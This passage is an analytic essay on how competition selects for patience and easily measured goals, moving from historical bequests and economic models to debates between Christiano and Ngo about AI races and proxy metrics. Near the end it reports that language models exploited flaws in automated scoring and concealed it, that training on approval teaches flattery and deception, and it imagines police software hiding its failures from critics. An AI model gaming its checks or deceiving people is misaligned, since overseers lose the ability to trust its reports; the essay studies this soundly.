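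This was still a decent result for a charity, but it failed as a way of gaining influence relative to everyone else. The American economy grew much faster than the two funds over those 200 years, helped by new land, new inventions and tens of millions of immigrants, so the funds' share of the country's wealth fell. In the growth equation, the patient principal's only rival is someone who spends more than she does, but the Franklin funds also had to keep up with people who arrived with nothing and built something new.

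### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a merchant banker from a family of Swiss financiers, settled in England in 1760 and made a fortune. A substantial part of it came from the transatlantic slave economy, according to English Heritage's *History of Brodsworth Hall*. When he died in 1797, he left his widow and children what most people would consider a comfortable provision. He put the rest, about £600,000, in a trust. The trustees had to reinvest all its income in land until the death of every son, grandson and more distant male-line descendant who was alive or already conceived when he died. Only then could they divide the estate among the eldest male descendants of his three sons, so nobody living when he died could receive any of the accumulated fund.

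Lawyers worked out that if the last of these people lived another seventy years, the fund would exceed £19 million at 5 per cent interest. The Scottish Law Commission's history of the case compares the original £600,000 with a perpetual loan of £500,000 that the prime minister, William Pitt, had obtained from the Bank of England a few years earlier. The fund was therefore forecast to grow to dozens of times the size of that government loan.

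The family went to court within nine months. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will unkind and illiberal but found that it broke no rule, so in 1799 he upheld it. He then brought a bill to Parliament to prevent more wills like it. In the debate, Lord Hawkesbury warned of too great a mass of property in the hands of an individual, "to the danger and injury of the State". The official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* record a fear that endless accumulation might threaten the power of the Crown. The bill passed by 50 votes to 3 and became the Accumulations Act 1800. It let a trust add its income to its capital only for a limited period, such as the life of the person who set it up, or 21 years after his death.

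The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will, so his trust carried on. The last of the nine men whose lives it depended on died in 1856. By then, growing at 5 per cent a year, the fund should have been worth more than £10 million. When his heirs divided it in 1859, it came to little more than half a million, which was less than Thellusson had put in.

The litigation lasted about sixty years and produced more than 950 court orders. It cost about £150,000, which can explain only part of the loss. The estate brought in nearly £20,000 a year at the start, and even without reinvestment that would have added over £1 million by 1856. English Heritage reports that the trustees managed and enjoyed the Brodsworth estate for half a century, and that they and the lawyers seemed to benefit most from the will. Thellusson had set his family's spending from the fund at nothing, but the people managing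 the money and the people arguing over it raised the real c until it took up the whole return.

The growth equation also leaves out changes in the law. A patient principal who starts with 1 per cent of the wealth needs more than a century to reach half, and until then her rivals own most of it and can change the law to stop her. Parliament acted against Thellusson's fund on the basis of a forecast, before the fund had grown at all. American courts similarly intervened after a multimillionaire, inspired by Franklin, set up trusts in 1936 to run for up to a thousand years. According to Mental Floss, Pennsylvania's share alone might have reached $424 trillion, but the courts made the trusts pay out their income every year.

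The law can't be the only thing holding patient fortunes back. South Africa never limited accumulation, and in the Scottish Law Commission's view the country doesn't seem to have suffered as a result. If legal limits were the only obstacle, South Africa ought to have a few enormous patient fortunes by now. England largely dropped its rule against accumulation in 2009, though its trusts still face a separate limit of 125 years. Either few people want to leave their money growing for centuries, or the money tends to be lost when they try.

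Weak competition may also protect impatient principals. A reader of *Long Views Are Competitive* pointed out that since 1945 the great powers have enforced norms against conquest, so badly run states survive when stronger neighbours would once have taken them over. A government can therefore neglect its institutions for decades and still keep its territory, army and seat at the United Nations. The argument for patience assumes that principals who fall behind eventually lose influence, which is often no longer true of states.

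### Heirs, staff and long plans

Franklin and Thellusson both meant their money to grow after they died, so they had to rely on other people to carry out their plans. Anyone who cares about the next century is usually in the same position. In 2013 Christiano gave this as one of the main reasons selection for patience has worked so badly so far.

Part of the problem is that many patient people are patient only about their own lives. Someone who expects to live another T years, and doesn't mind what happens afterwards, will spend this fraction of her wealth in the coming year under the same logarithmic utility:

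c = ρ ÷ (1 − e^(−ρ × T))

If she has 30 years left and a discount rate of 1 per cent, this comes to 3.9 per cent, almost four times what she would spend if she expected to live for ever. An impatient man of the same age, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, spends 6.4 per cent. She still gets richer than he does for a while, but both plan to finish with nothing, so neither leaves any influence behind. Competition could favour patience over centuries only if that patience includes caring about what happens after one's death, which the Danish experiment did not measure.

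People who do care about the distant future run into Christiano's problem with copying. They can extend their influence only through children, heirs or employees, who resemble them loosely. A careful saver may have a son who spends freely. A foundation that lasts has to hire new staff, and since the staff decide what it does, its values drift towards those of the pool it hires from. The managers of Franklin's bequest to Boston were still helping young people into work in the 1980s, but by then they were lending to medical students, a change Franklin might well have approved of.

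The growth equation can show how much poor copying matters. Suppose that wealth passes on every 30 years. In that time, a patient principal with a four-point advantage increases her wealth by a factor of 3.3 relative to her impatient rivals. If all of it went to equally patient heirs in each generation, they would eventually own nearly everything. If some of it goes to heirs who are as impatient as everyone else, a small patient share grows only when patient people pass on more than 30 per cent of their wealth to patient heirs. If they pass on half, they end up with about 28 per cent of the total after each round of inheritance, and if they pass on 70 per cent, with about 57 per cent. Patience is still an advantage in all these cases, but the impatient never disappear, because some wealth passes to impatient heirs in every generation.

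When the difference in patience is smaller, the advantage it gives is more easily lost through inheritance. With an advantage of one percentage point, patient principals have to pass on about three-quarters of their wealth to patient heirs just to keep their share from shrinking. Christiano thought better copying was perhaps the most fundamental change machine intelligence would bring, because its makers could choose the next generation's values directly.

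Christiano's other explanation for the weakness of selection was that people and animals rarely work backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives towards something nearby, and evolution has shaped those drives so that following them tends to produce offspring and resources anyway. Christiano thought organisations were similar. Those that enjoy growth for its own sake expand easily, while those that want growth only as a means to something else struggle to expand without compromising their values. On this view, most of history provides little evidence about what competition would do to principals who could plan properly, because there have been so few of them.

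Hanson gave more weight to the quality of the plans. He thought one of the main obstacles to taking a long view was that long-term plans are usually bad, and he blamed this mostly on incentives. A failed five-year plan may end a manager's career, but someone who writes a fifty-year plan can retire comfortably before anyone finds out that it was wrong. If long projects go wrong more often for this reason, patient principals earn a lower return on them, and a return four percentage points lower each year would cancel the entire advantage in the table.

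This objection has less force against plain saving. A patient principal can hold shares or land and decide later what to do with them. Franklin's apprenticeship scheme stopped making sense within a century, but the money kept growing once the managers put it into ordinary investments. Bad planning therefore hurts patient people less if they keep their influence flexible than if they commit early to a particular project, although they then have to find heirs or trustees who will eventually use that influence for the original purpose.

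Hanson considered several ways to bring about a long view sooner. He hoped that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could reward good long-range forecasts, though he admitted that few people had tried them over long periods. He doubted that longer lives would help much, since even immortals might prefer the short run. If ordinary people couldn't learn to take a long view in any setting, he was willing to consider organisations that mostly ran themselves, such as investment funds free to reinvest everything they earned, and to let competition select those that grew best. No heirs could spoil these funds, and no family could sue them. They would also pursue goals that no living person shared. This made Hanson hesitate, but he feared that ruling out such funds would mean neglecting the future forever.

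## Why patient principals can behave short-sightedly

The growth equation assumes that a patient principal has as long as she needs for her savings to compound. In practice, firms go bankrupt and governments fall, and a principal who may not survive the next month has good reason to focus on that month first. She can then look just like someone who doesn't care about the future. If all the rivals in a market chase quick results, competition may have removed the patient ones, or it may have left them in place and given them reason to chase quick results too.

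### A contest with a weekly deadline

In online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, a defender of the paper proposed a small model of how people might lose control. Two teams, each made up of people and AI systems, compete for power. Both start with their people in charge, and each then decides whether its people should stay in charge for the coming week. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A's people ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by then. Team B's people ask for the same, provided they are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive, but its people would no longer be in charge.

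The model contains no discount rates, so its result doesn't depend on anyone being impatient. Suppose team B's people care mainly about their great-grandchildren. If they have less power than team A on Sunday night, they are gone on Monday, along with their plans for the next century, so they need power by Sunday as much as anyone does.

Patient principals may want to survive the short term even more than impatient ones do, because they value later income more. Suppose a team can spend 20 today to raise its chance of getting through the week by five percentage points, and that if it survives it will receive 10 a year for ever. At a discount rate of ρ, that income is worth 10 ÷ ρ today, so the extra five points are worth 0.5 ÷ ρ. For a team with a discount rate of 1 per cent, this comes to 50, so it spends the 20. For a team with a rate of 5 per cent, it comes to 10, so it keeps its money.

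A danger that nobody can reduce also makes patient principals look impatient. A principal with a 1 per cent chance of being eliminated each week has only a 59 per cent chance of lasting the year. If they were safe, she and her impatient rival would both give up £1 now for £1.60 in a year's time. Under this danger, the £1.60 is worth only 94p now to her and 90p to him, so both refuse. Someone who didn't know about the danger would conclude that both had discount rates above 60 per cent.

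A sceptic in the same discussion asked why only the stronger team should survive the week, and whether team B would lose power once or go on losing it. The weekly deadline matters so much only if coming second eliminates a team. Most firms that have a worse week than their rivals are still trading the week after. If team B only falls a little behind, it can again use its patience to save and catch up. A principal with the four-point growth advantage from the earlier example needs less than three years to make up a one-off loss of a tenth of her wealth, but she would never catch up if she lost a tenth every year.

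The sceptic thought that keeping people in charge would set a company back only once. He imagines two AI companies that start level on average, though either could be up to three months ahead. If company B delays for a month to work on safety, its chance of finishing first falls from a half to a third. If that work succeeds only half the time, B has a one-in-six chance of winning with AI that it can trust. B makes this large sacrifice because its AI isn't yet reliable, and again the result doesn't depend on anyone's discount rate.

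### Long-term projects that endanger the firm

Firms often turn down projects that would pay off for decades, and observers often blame this on impatience. Suppose a firm earns its owner 10 a year for as long as it survives. A long-term project would add 2 a year, but it would tie up cash that the firm may need in a price war, and so raise the chance of elimination by 30 percentage points. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the firm is otherwise safe, that the danger comes at once, and that the extra income starts straight away if the firm survives. Then

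expected loss = 0.3 × 10 ÷ ρ = 3 ÷ ρ

expected gain = 0.7 × 2 ÷ ρ = 1.4 ÷ ρ

The loss is larger than the gain at every discount rate, because ρ divides both.

| Discount rate | Value without the project | Value with the project | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 840 | −160 |
| 5% | 200 | 168 | −32 |
| 20% | 50 | 42 | −8 |

Every owner in the table refuses, and the most patient one would lose the most by accepting. They would accept only if the project added about 4.3 a year or the extra danger fell below about 17 points. Each threshold is the same for all three owners.

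Discount rates matter when the danger and the benefit arrive at different times. If the project adds 6 a year, but only after twenty years, an owner with a discount rate of 1 per cent would accept the immediate danger and an owner with a rate of 5 per cent would refuse. So a refusal can be a sign of impatience only if we know that a patient owner facing the same danger would have accepted.

### Races for a lasting prize

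A lasting prize is worth more to a patient competitor. A prize that pays 1 a year for ever is worth 100 to someone with a discount rate of 1 per cent and 20 to someone with a rate of 5 per cent. In a standard contest model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. When these two compete, the patient one spends about 13.9, the impatient one spends about 2.8, and the patient one wins five times out of six. Two impatient rivals would spend 5 each, and two patient ones would spend 25 each. If part of the patient rivals' effort meant skipping tests or launching a half-finished product, people might well accuse them of short-term thinking.

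McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, applied similar reasoning to war. Two sides compete over a prize in every period. They can share it peacefully, but each then has to keep paying for arms to protect its bargaining position. War destroys some of the prize, but it also eliminates the loser, so the winner keeps everything afterwards and no longer needs to arm. If E is what the two sides together spend on arms each year and D is the value that war destroys, their condition for war amounts to

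E ÷ ρ > D

The left side is today's value of all future spending on arms, which grows as the discount rate ρ falls. With E at 1 and D at 30, war breaks out when ρ is below about 3.3 per cent. Two rivals with discount rates of 1 per cent would therefore fight, while rates of 5 per cent would leave them in an armed peace.

McBride and Skaperdas tested this on 72 people in a university laboratory in California. Each pair competed for 100 points a round, and each player gave up 30 points a round for the equivalent of arms. The players could split the 100 points if both agreed, but either could start a fight instead. A fight destroyed 30 points, and the computer picked the winner at random. The experimenters varied the chance that the game would go on for another round, and in theory players should have switched to fighting once that chance passed one third. Players chose to fight 27 per cent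 of the time when the game was certain to end after one round, 63 per cent when the chance of another round was a half, and 66 per cent when it was three-quarters. The experimenters varied how long the game was likely to last, but not the players' own patience. Both players in a pair also faced the same chance of another round, so the experiment can't show whether patient people beat impatient ones.

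The result is surprising because a longer future usually makes people behave better. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The more likely they were to meet again, the less they cheated. McBride and Skaperdas used the same continuation probabilities so that readers could compare the two experiments. A player who cheats in Dal Bó's games may face retaliation in a later round, whereas a rival eliminated in a conflict can't retaliate. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, had already found in a model of conflict that waste can increase when both sides value the future more.

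Patience has a different effect when everyone stands to lose from the race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

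*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks to introduce a model of two firms whose research might cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that believes its rival is about to stop should take another step if the step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster, for example if it gains 3 per cent more profit for a 2 per cent risk. The extra profit and the disaster both apply to the firm's whole future, so the discount rate cancels for the same reason as in the table. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the two percentages are equal. But if they find out after a long enough delay, both may keep going until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh stress that this excessive risk-taking arises "even with risk-neutral, patient agents".

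In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. If the danger keeps growing as the gap widens, patient firms are more inclined to hold back, because they care more about the later, more dangerous years. If the danger is constant once AI is ahead of safety, patience makes no difference.

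In the constant case, the outcome depends on the yearly rate of disaster. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves half as fast as AI can. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if it knows its rival will always race. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Secrecy can lead them to race, because the longer a firm can hide a new model before releasing it, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Both firms have the same discount rate, so the model leaves open whether a patient firm would beat an impatient one.

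A firm's position in the race may matter more than its patience. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, with 100 points for winning the race. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. This chance was the same for everyone, so players who turned to unsafe moves after falling behind could expect the game to last as long as the players ahead of them could.

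### Managers and the share price

A hired manager may act short-sightedly even if the firm's owner is patient and no rival threatens the firm. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) explains how this can happen in a model where nobody makes a mistake. Stein was answering other economists who thought managers had no reason to inflate profits because investors would see through it.

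The manager in the model wants her firm to earn as much as possible over the long run, but she also cares about today's share price, because she may plan to sell some of her shares or fear a takeover that would force her to sell them. She can raise this year's earnings by cutting something investors can't see, such as the time staff spend looking after customers, but the firm then loses a larger sum next year. Investors know that good years tend to follow good years, so they use this year's earnings to forecast later ones.

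Suppose investors discount future earnings at 5 per cent, and each extra £1 of earnings this year leads them to expect another 20p in every later year. The value of the firm's shares goes up by 20p ÷ 0.05, or £4. If the manager is going to sell 5 per cent of her shares, she counts 20p of that as a gain, on top of the £1. In general, the most she will sacrifice next year to show another £1 this year is

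(1 + r) ÷ (1 − s) × (1 + s × a ÷ r)

where r is the investors' discount rate, s is the fraction of her shares she expects to sell, and a is the amount that £1 of earnings adds to the forecast for each later year. With these numbers it comes to £1.33. If she planned to keep all her shares, it would be £1.05. She turns down any hidden investment that returns less than 33 per cent, although she and her investors all discount the future at 5 per cent.

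If the investors become more patient, the manager behaves worse. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, her limit rises to £2.13, when it should be £1.01. Patient investors care more about distant earnings, so news about those earnings moves the share price further, and she gains more by faking good news. This assumes that she still expects to sell the same fraction of her shares. Patient owners could reduce the problem by making her hold them for longer.

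Investors know that managers inflate their earnings, and they subtract the right amount from the reported figures before making their forecasts. But they can't see what any one manager has cut, so they would subtract the same amount from an honest manager's figures and undervalue her firm. She therefore inflates her earnings too. The share price is right on average, but each year the firm is poorer than it would have been if no managers had inflated their earnings.

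The economist Michael Jensen took managers' complaints about the stock market less seriously. He thought that investor pressure mostly stopped managers from wasting money, and pointed out that share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investments, which would be odd if investors disliked long-term spending. Stein replied that share prices would also rise in his model, because if managers accept only projects that return at least 33 per cent, any project they announce is likely to be excellent. This is a good answer to Jensen, but it makes the theory hard to test, and Stein conceded that managers are most likely to cut investments that leave no trace in the accounts.

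He did offer some suggestive evidence. In a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies, American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives, and Japanese executives ranked it last. Japanese firms faced a much lower risk of hostile takeover. Analog Devices, an American chip-maker, set up a branch in 1980 to invest in young technology firms. Those firms' losses did not appear in Analog's own profit figures until 1985, when a change in accounting rules forced the company to include them. The branch invested $9.7 million in 1984 but only $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while the company's own research budget kept growing. The new rules gave nobody at Analog a reason to care less about long-term returns, so the drop may reflect concern about reported profits, although the company may instead have run out of promising start-ups.

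### When impatience does help

Impatient principals can gain on patient ones in a lean period if the patient ones have tied up their money. Suppose a patient principal has put everything into young walnut orchards, which will pay well in twenty years and whose value grows four percentage points a year faster than a bank deposit. In a bad year nobody will lend to her, and she has to sell at half price. This cancels about 17 years of her faster growth. If such years come more than once every 17 years, she will fall behind someone who leaves his money in the bank because he means to spend it soon.

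A patient principal who anticipates this can keep some cash in reserve. If holding the cash lowers her growth by one percentage point a year, her wealth still grows three points faster than her rival's. Stein gave firms similar advice, since a firm with cash needn't sell new shares and its managers can worry less about the share price. Impatient people also tend to have less saved. Lean periods therefore help them only when patient people misjudge the danger or can't afford to insure against it.

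Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved that a firm with uncertain earnings is certain to fail eventually if its owner maximises the discounted value of her dividends. She takes money out once the firm's reserves seem large enough, so a long enough run of losses will one day use them up. Many other ways of running a firm give it some chance of lasting for ever. The survivors in this model are likely to be firms that hold more cash than any owner who discounts the future would want.

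Impatience can also help when the rewards of a risk come before the danger. If the project that adds 2 a year carries its 30 per cent chance of elimination only after twenty years, an owner with a discount rate of 5 per cent accepts it and an owner with a rate of 1 per cent refuses. Impatient owners earn a fifth more for twenty years. After that, three in ten of them go out of business, and as a group they earn less than the patient owners. Their lead lasts only if they use those twenty years to buy out rivals or change the law in their favour.

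Short-sighted firms can gain an advantage over patient ones when the danger falls on everyone. A firm that drops out of a race towards a shared disaster loses its place but is no safer, because its rival can still cause the disaster alone. If the disaster never comes, the firm that kept racing is ahead. A patient firm can avoid falling behind by racing too, and it may well do so if it expects its rival to race whatever happens.

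## Why easily checked goals are easier to pursue

Few principals do all their own work. A baker with three shops has to leave two of them to other people. She can't watch them all day, so she rewards the results she can check, and she gets more of those results. If she also wants something she can't check, the same rewards may draw effort away from it, however patient she is.

### Two bakers

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this problem to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage. Earlier economic models implied that employers should usually tie pay to results. But most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for one part draws attention away from the others. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing,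 which the tests didn't cover. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

To see how the model works, suppose a baker wants to sell bread and also to make the street friendlier. Her assistant divides the day between the counter, where the till records every sale, and the neighbours, where nothing records what she achieves. The assistant likes the job enough to work eight hours without a bonus, and doesn't mind how she divides them. Longer days are increasingly tiresome, and a day of T hours costs her the equivalent of £5 × (T − 8)². The baker needs both kinds of work, and the day is worth this many pounds to her:

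80 × √(hours at the counter × hours with neighbours)

On a fixed wage, the assistant is happy to spend four hours at the counter and four with the neighbours, as the baker asks, and the day is worth £320. The baker then adds a bonus of £20 for every hour's worth of sales. The assistant stays for ten hours, after which the bonus no longer makes up for the extra effort. She spends all ten at the counter, since time with the neighbours earns her nothing extra, and the value of the day falls to zero. Even a bonus of a penny would have led her to stop spending time with the neighbours.

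A rival across the road cares only about sales, and each hour at the counter is worth £40 to him. He too gets £320 of value from eight hours on a fixed wage. If he pays the £20 bonus, he gets ten hours, worth £400. The longer day costs his assistant £20, which leaves £380 for the two of them to share. The first baker could also reach £380 if she could check both kinds of work and pay the same bonus for each. Because she can't check one of them, she loses £60 a day compared with the rival.

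Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is best whenever the job is worthless without the unmeasured part and the worker cares only about the total amount of work. These are strong assumptions. They also give a more general formula, which has a simple form when the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all:

best bonus = v − k × u

Here v and u are what another hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer, and k is how many unmeasured hours the worker gives up for each extra measured one. If v is £20 and u is £30, the best bonus is £20 when k is 0, £5 when k is a half, and minus £10 when k is 1, so in the last case the employer would do best to penalise the measured work. k can also be negative, because an assistant may get to know the neighbours while she serves them, so that selling makes the friendly work easier. If k is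 minus a half, the best bonus is £35, and the baker with the vaguer goal should pay a larger bonus than a rival who wants only sales. So a goal that is hard to check puts its owner at a disadvantage only when it competes for effort with something she can check.

Some real contracts fit the model. Homeowners rarely write penalties for lateness into contracts with builders, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial buyers often do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to their greater ability to specify and monitor the quality of the work, so that a builder can't save time by doing it badly. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King ran about 30 per cent of their restaurants themselves and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90 per cent of her sales revenue after royalties, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically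 got no bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee also owned the future value of her restaurant, so she had a reason not to ruin its reputation to increase this month's takings, even though nobody could measure that reputation well.

The first baker can also split the job, hiring one person to sell bread on commission and another to look after the neighbours on a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should group tasks this way, with the easily measured ones in one job and the rest in another. Splitting the job reduces her loss but doesn't remove it, because she still cannot reward the second person for doing more.

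In Stein's model, investors' reading of the accounts distorts a manager's choices, whereas here the bonus the employer offers distorts them. Neither model shows whether the rival's £60 a day will let him take over the street, since he might spend the money on holidays rather than on the business.

### Metrics and reality

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that advantages like this would decide humanity's future. Much of his 2021 essay on the risks of AI that doesn't act as an agent with its own goals dealt with Part I of Christiano's story. Ngo thought the claims were exceptional and the public evidence for them thin, amounting to half a blog post and Clarke's follow-up. He argued that new technology usually does more good than harm, and that people tend to stop uses that turn out badly. Google's search engine pursues easily measured targets, yet it has given people much better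 access to information.

Ngo also thought the competitive pressure was weak. He thought voters did not scrutinise laws, and would have been very happy if they had started to. The biggest technology companies had such large cash reserves that they did not have to push a metric as high as possible. He saw innovation, which is hard to measure, as the main driver of the economy. Police software that hid its own failures would have to deceive determined critics for months or years, which takes general reasoning. Ngo expected that an AI capable of this would also be easier to train on vague goals, much as people can follow a vague instruction.

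Christiano replied that he was predicting AI would make measurable goals easier to pursue compared with other goals, not that competition would get fiercer. Firms, governments and people have a mixture of objectives, he wrote, and those with easily measured ones are "more successful, and so control an increasing fraction of resources". Ngo later added a note to his essay saying he seemed to have misread the original argument and no longer fully endorsed that part.

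Ngo still disagreed about which organisations succeed. He thought Christiano's claim holds only where an organisation's success is decided by people who look at easily measured metrics, "and not by reality". He argued that a company that rewards employees for beliefs that are correct in easily measured ways will lose to one whose employees think in useful ways, and that a company pursuing revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one pursuing sustainable revenue growth. He was more worried about organisations that depend on the approval of politicians who look only at figures. But he thought politicians themselves felt little pressure to improve their figures, since they ignored most of what economists told them about raising national income.

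Christiano answered that earning more money, gaining more users and surviving over the long term are easily measured goals too. Firms benefit because these goals connect to shorter-term measures. This month's profit, for example, adds to the wealth the firm will have in ten years. Charities often guide their work by a single bottom-line figure, and he thought they seemed better at achieving what such figures measure, including attracting donors. He attributed the advantage mainly to "internal coherence / stability".

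He didn't explain what he meant, but it might work like this. Two departments of a firm that wants money can settle a dispute by working out which plan makes more, and a new manager can take over her predecessor's target. A foundation that wants people to flourish has to argue about what flourishing means each time it chooses between two projects, and each new member of staff may give a slightly different answer. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, give a related reason. To choose consistently among many options, an organisation has to be able to rank them, which amounts to placing them all on one scale. An easily measured goal provides a scale that all departments can use from the start.

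Ngo's examples are mostly about how a firm pursues its goal, while Christiano's claim is about what the goal is. A company that wants to be rich in thirty years has a measurable goal, and it may well pursue that goal by hiring people whose judgement nobody can score. It can beat a rival that rewards its staff for this quarter's revenue. This supports Ngo's point that firms relying on crude metrics lose, but the winner's goal was also measurable, though only after thirty years. None of his examples shows a firm winning because its final goal was hard to check.

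Christiano's argument also has gaps. His remark about charities was an impression, and he gave no figures to support it. His claim that success brings resources fails for goals like the mayor's firework display, which is easy to measure but brings the mayor no lasting power.

### When a proxy fails

Ngo's claim that reality punishes bad metrics is partly about when proxies fail and who suffers. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who feared an outbreak of plague, began paying rat catchers for each dead rat. When the corpses piled up, the officials paid for tails instead and opened the scheme to everyone, at one cent a tail. People delivered thousands. Soon live rats without tails were running around the city, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the money. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

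John and colleagues use this story to introduce two conditions that together create pressure on a proxy. People must gain or lose according to the proxy, and there must be ways of raising it that do little for the goal. The pressure grows as people have more at stake. John and colleagues also expect proxies to fail more often in complicated systems, which offer more ways to raise a score, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously.

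Pressure doesn't always lead to failure, and much depends on whether the person who chose the proxy suffers when it goes wrong. Suppose a sales department rewards its staff for the number of telephone calls they make. The staff keep their calls short, sales fall, and the firm loses money until somebody changes the target or the firm goes bankrupt. John and colleagues contrast this with a probably invented story about a Soviet nail factory that customers could not drive out of business. The planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, so it made millions of flimsy ones. They then rewarded it for weight, and it made a single gigantic nail.

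This is a more exact version of Ngo's argument, but it also shows the argument's limits. Bankruptcy removes firms whose internal targets are bad proxies for profit. But suppose an owner wants her customers to live well and uses profit as a proxy for that. If the most profitable product makes them miserable and they keep buying it, her firm will still flourish. Market selection therefore improves the proxies firms use for profit, but may not improve the proxies they use for other goals.

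Competition can keep a poor proxy in use. John and colleagues describe how Princeton University tried on its own to halt the steady rise in students' grades. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up. This is the kind of case that worried Ngo, because the university's success depended on people who kept using a poor measure.

The philosopher Sven Neth asks more generally when pursuing a proxy makes things worse. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, builds on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy covers only some of the things that matter. In his example, the value of the world is happiness plus beauty, written x + y. Limited resources mean that

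2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra unit of either one costs twice as much as the last. The best available world has about 3.32 units of each, with a total value of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and people maximise happiness alone, they end up with 4.25 units of happiness, no beauty and a total value of 4.25. Had they begun with 3 units of each, the total would have fallen from 6 to 4.25. Had they begun with 2 of each, it would have risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

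Beauty falls to zero because, as long as any is left, people can raise the proxy by trading a little of it for a little more happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the same thing happens to everything a proxy leaves out, provided that people push the proxy to its maximum and resources are limited. Neth adds that this leaves people worse off than when they started if some omitted thing matters so much that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it entirely. He thinks this condition often holds, and it seems plausible for most people's values. But the result describes only the end of the process, not how long it takes, and a proxy may do a lot of good along the way.

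Neth's most practical remedy is to pursue a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. That is hard to notice, though, because people usually adopt a proxy when they can't directly measure what they care about. The harm may also arrive late or have several possible causes. Even if a firm notices the harm and stops, it may lose customers to a competitor that carries on.

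Suppose that x in Neth's example is an owner's wealth and y is everything else she cares about. An owner who chooses the best mixture has 3.32 units of wealth, and one who pursues wealth alone has 4.25, or 28 per cent more. The second owner may have made a terrible bargain by his own standards, but he is richer. The failure of his proxy weakens him against rivals only if what he neglected helps him to make money, as good judgement and loyal customers do. (The first owner might do better to gather wealth first and spend it on other things later.)

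### Cheap feedback and expensive feedback

Ease of checking matters more in machine learning because a developer training an AI needs feedback on an enormous number of attempts, while a shop manager may learn from one annual review. This led Ngo to distinguish between feedback that is easy enough to collect for training and feedback that people can use to judge a system after deployment. Ratings of single answers are an example of the first kind. A year-long study of whether police software has reduced crime is much harder to carry out, but a city might need only one to judge the software.

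Ngo argued that people can judge AI by much better measures than those they train it on. A system that has never trained on the results of year-long studies has had no chance to learn to cheat them. He expected whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people, to study the most powerful systems for years. Another commenter suggested that such feedback could be 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive than training feedback, because people need it only once for each system.

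Christiano expected the gap to be smaller because developers will keep looking for training methods that produce systems that judges like, so the judges' measures will shape the systems too. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans, or train a model to predict what the judges would say. He also argued that if training already works for tasks that take anywhere from a second to a month, it has covered about six powers of ten in task length, and reaching two years adds only about one more. Ngo replied that selection over years is very weak because it is slow, and that people get most of their results from deliberate design and from trial and error over days or weeks.

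Developers may judge AI by measures that miss what people really want. Christiano imagined developers who train AI on people's ratings after a week and judge it by their ratings after a year, when what matters is how people would rate the results after a hundred years. He thought this would be much easier than the real situation, because all three measures are of the same kind. Even so, he saw a significant chance that the systems would do well for a year and then go wrong.

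By this stage they were mostly discussing how an AI extends what it has learned to longer tasks. Ngo expected it to learn to follow instructions, which wouldn't favour measurable goals in particular. Christiano thought it might just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. By the end, Ngo said he had become much more sympathetic to the argument, and Christiano thought it quite likely that his own story was unrealistic in several ways.

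If AI is obedient, Ngo is right about what it tries to do, but it may still be better at some tasks than others. An AI that tries to make the street friendlier may have had very little practice, because nobody could mark its attempts. The difficulty of getting feedback would then still favour principals with easily checked goals.

### What current AI does well

Developers now do a great deal of training with rewards that a computer can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries a problem many times, a program compares each answer with the correct one or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Nobody has to read the attempts, whereas training a model to write a moving speech requires people to judge the results, or another model that imitates their judgments.

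Automatic checking doesn't guarantee honest work. Neth cites research in which language models exploited flaws in the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks and concealed it. Training on people's approval can fail too, by teaching models to flatter and deceive their users.

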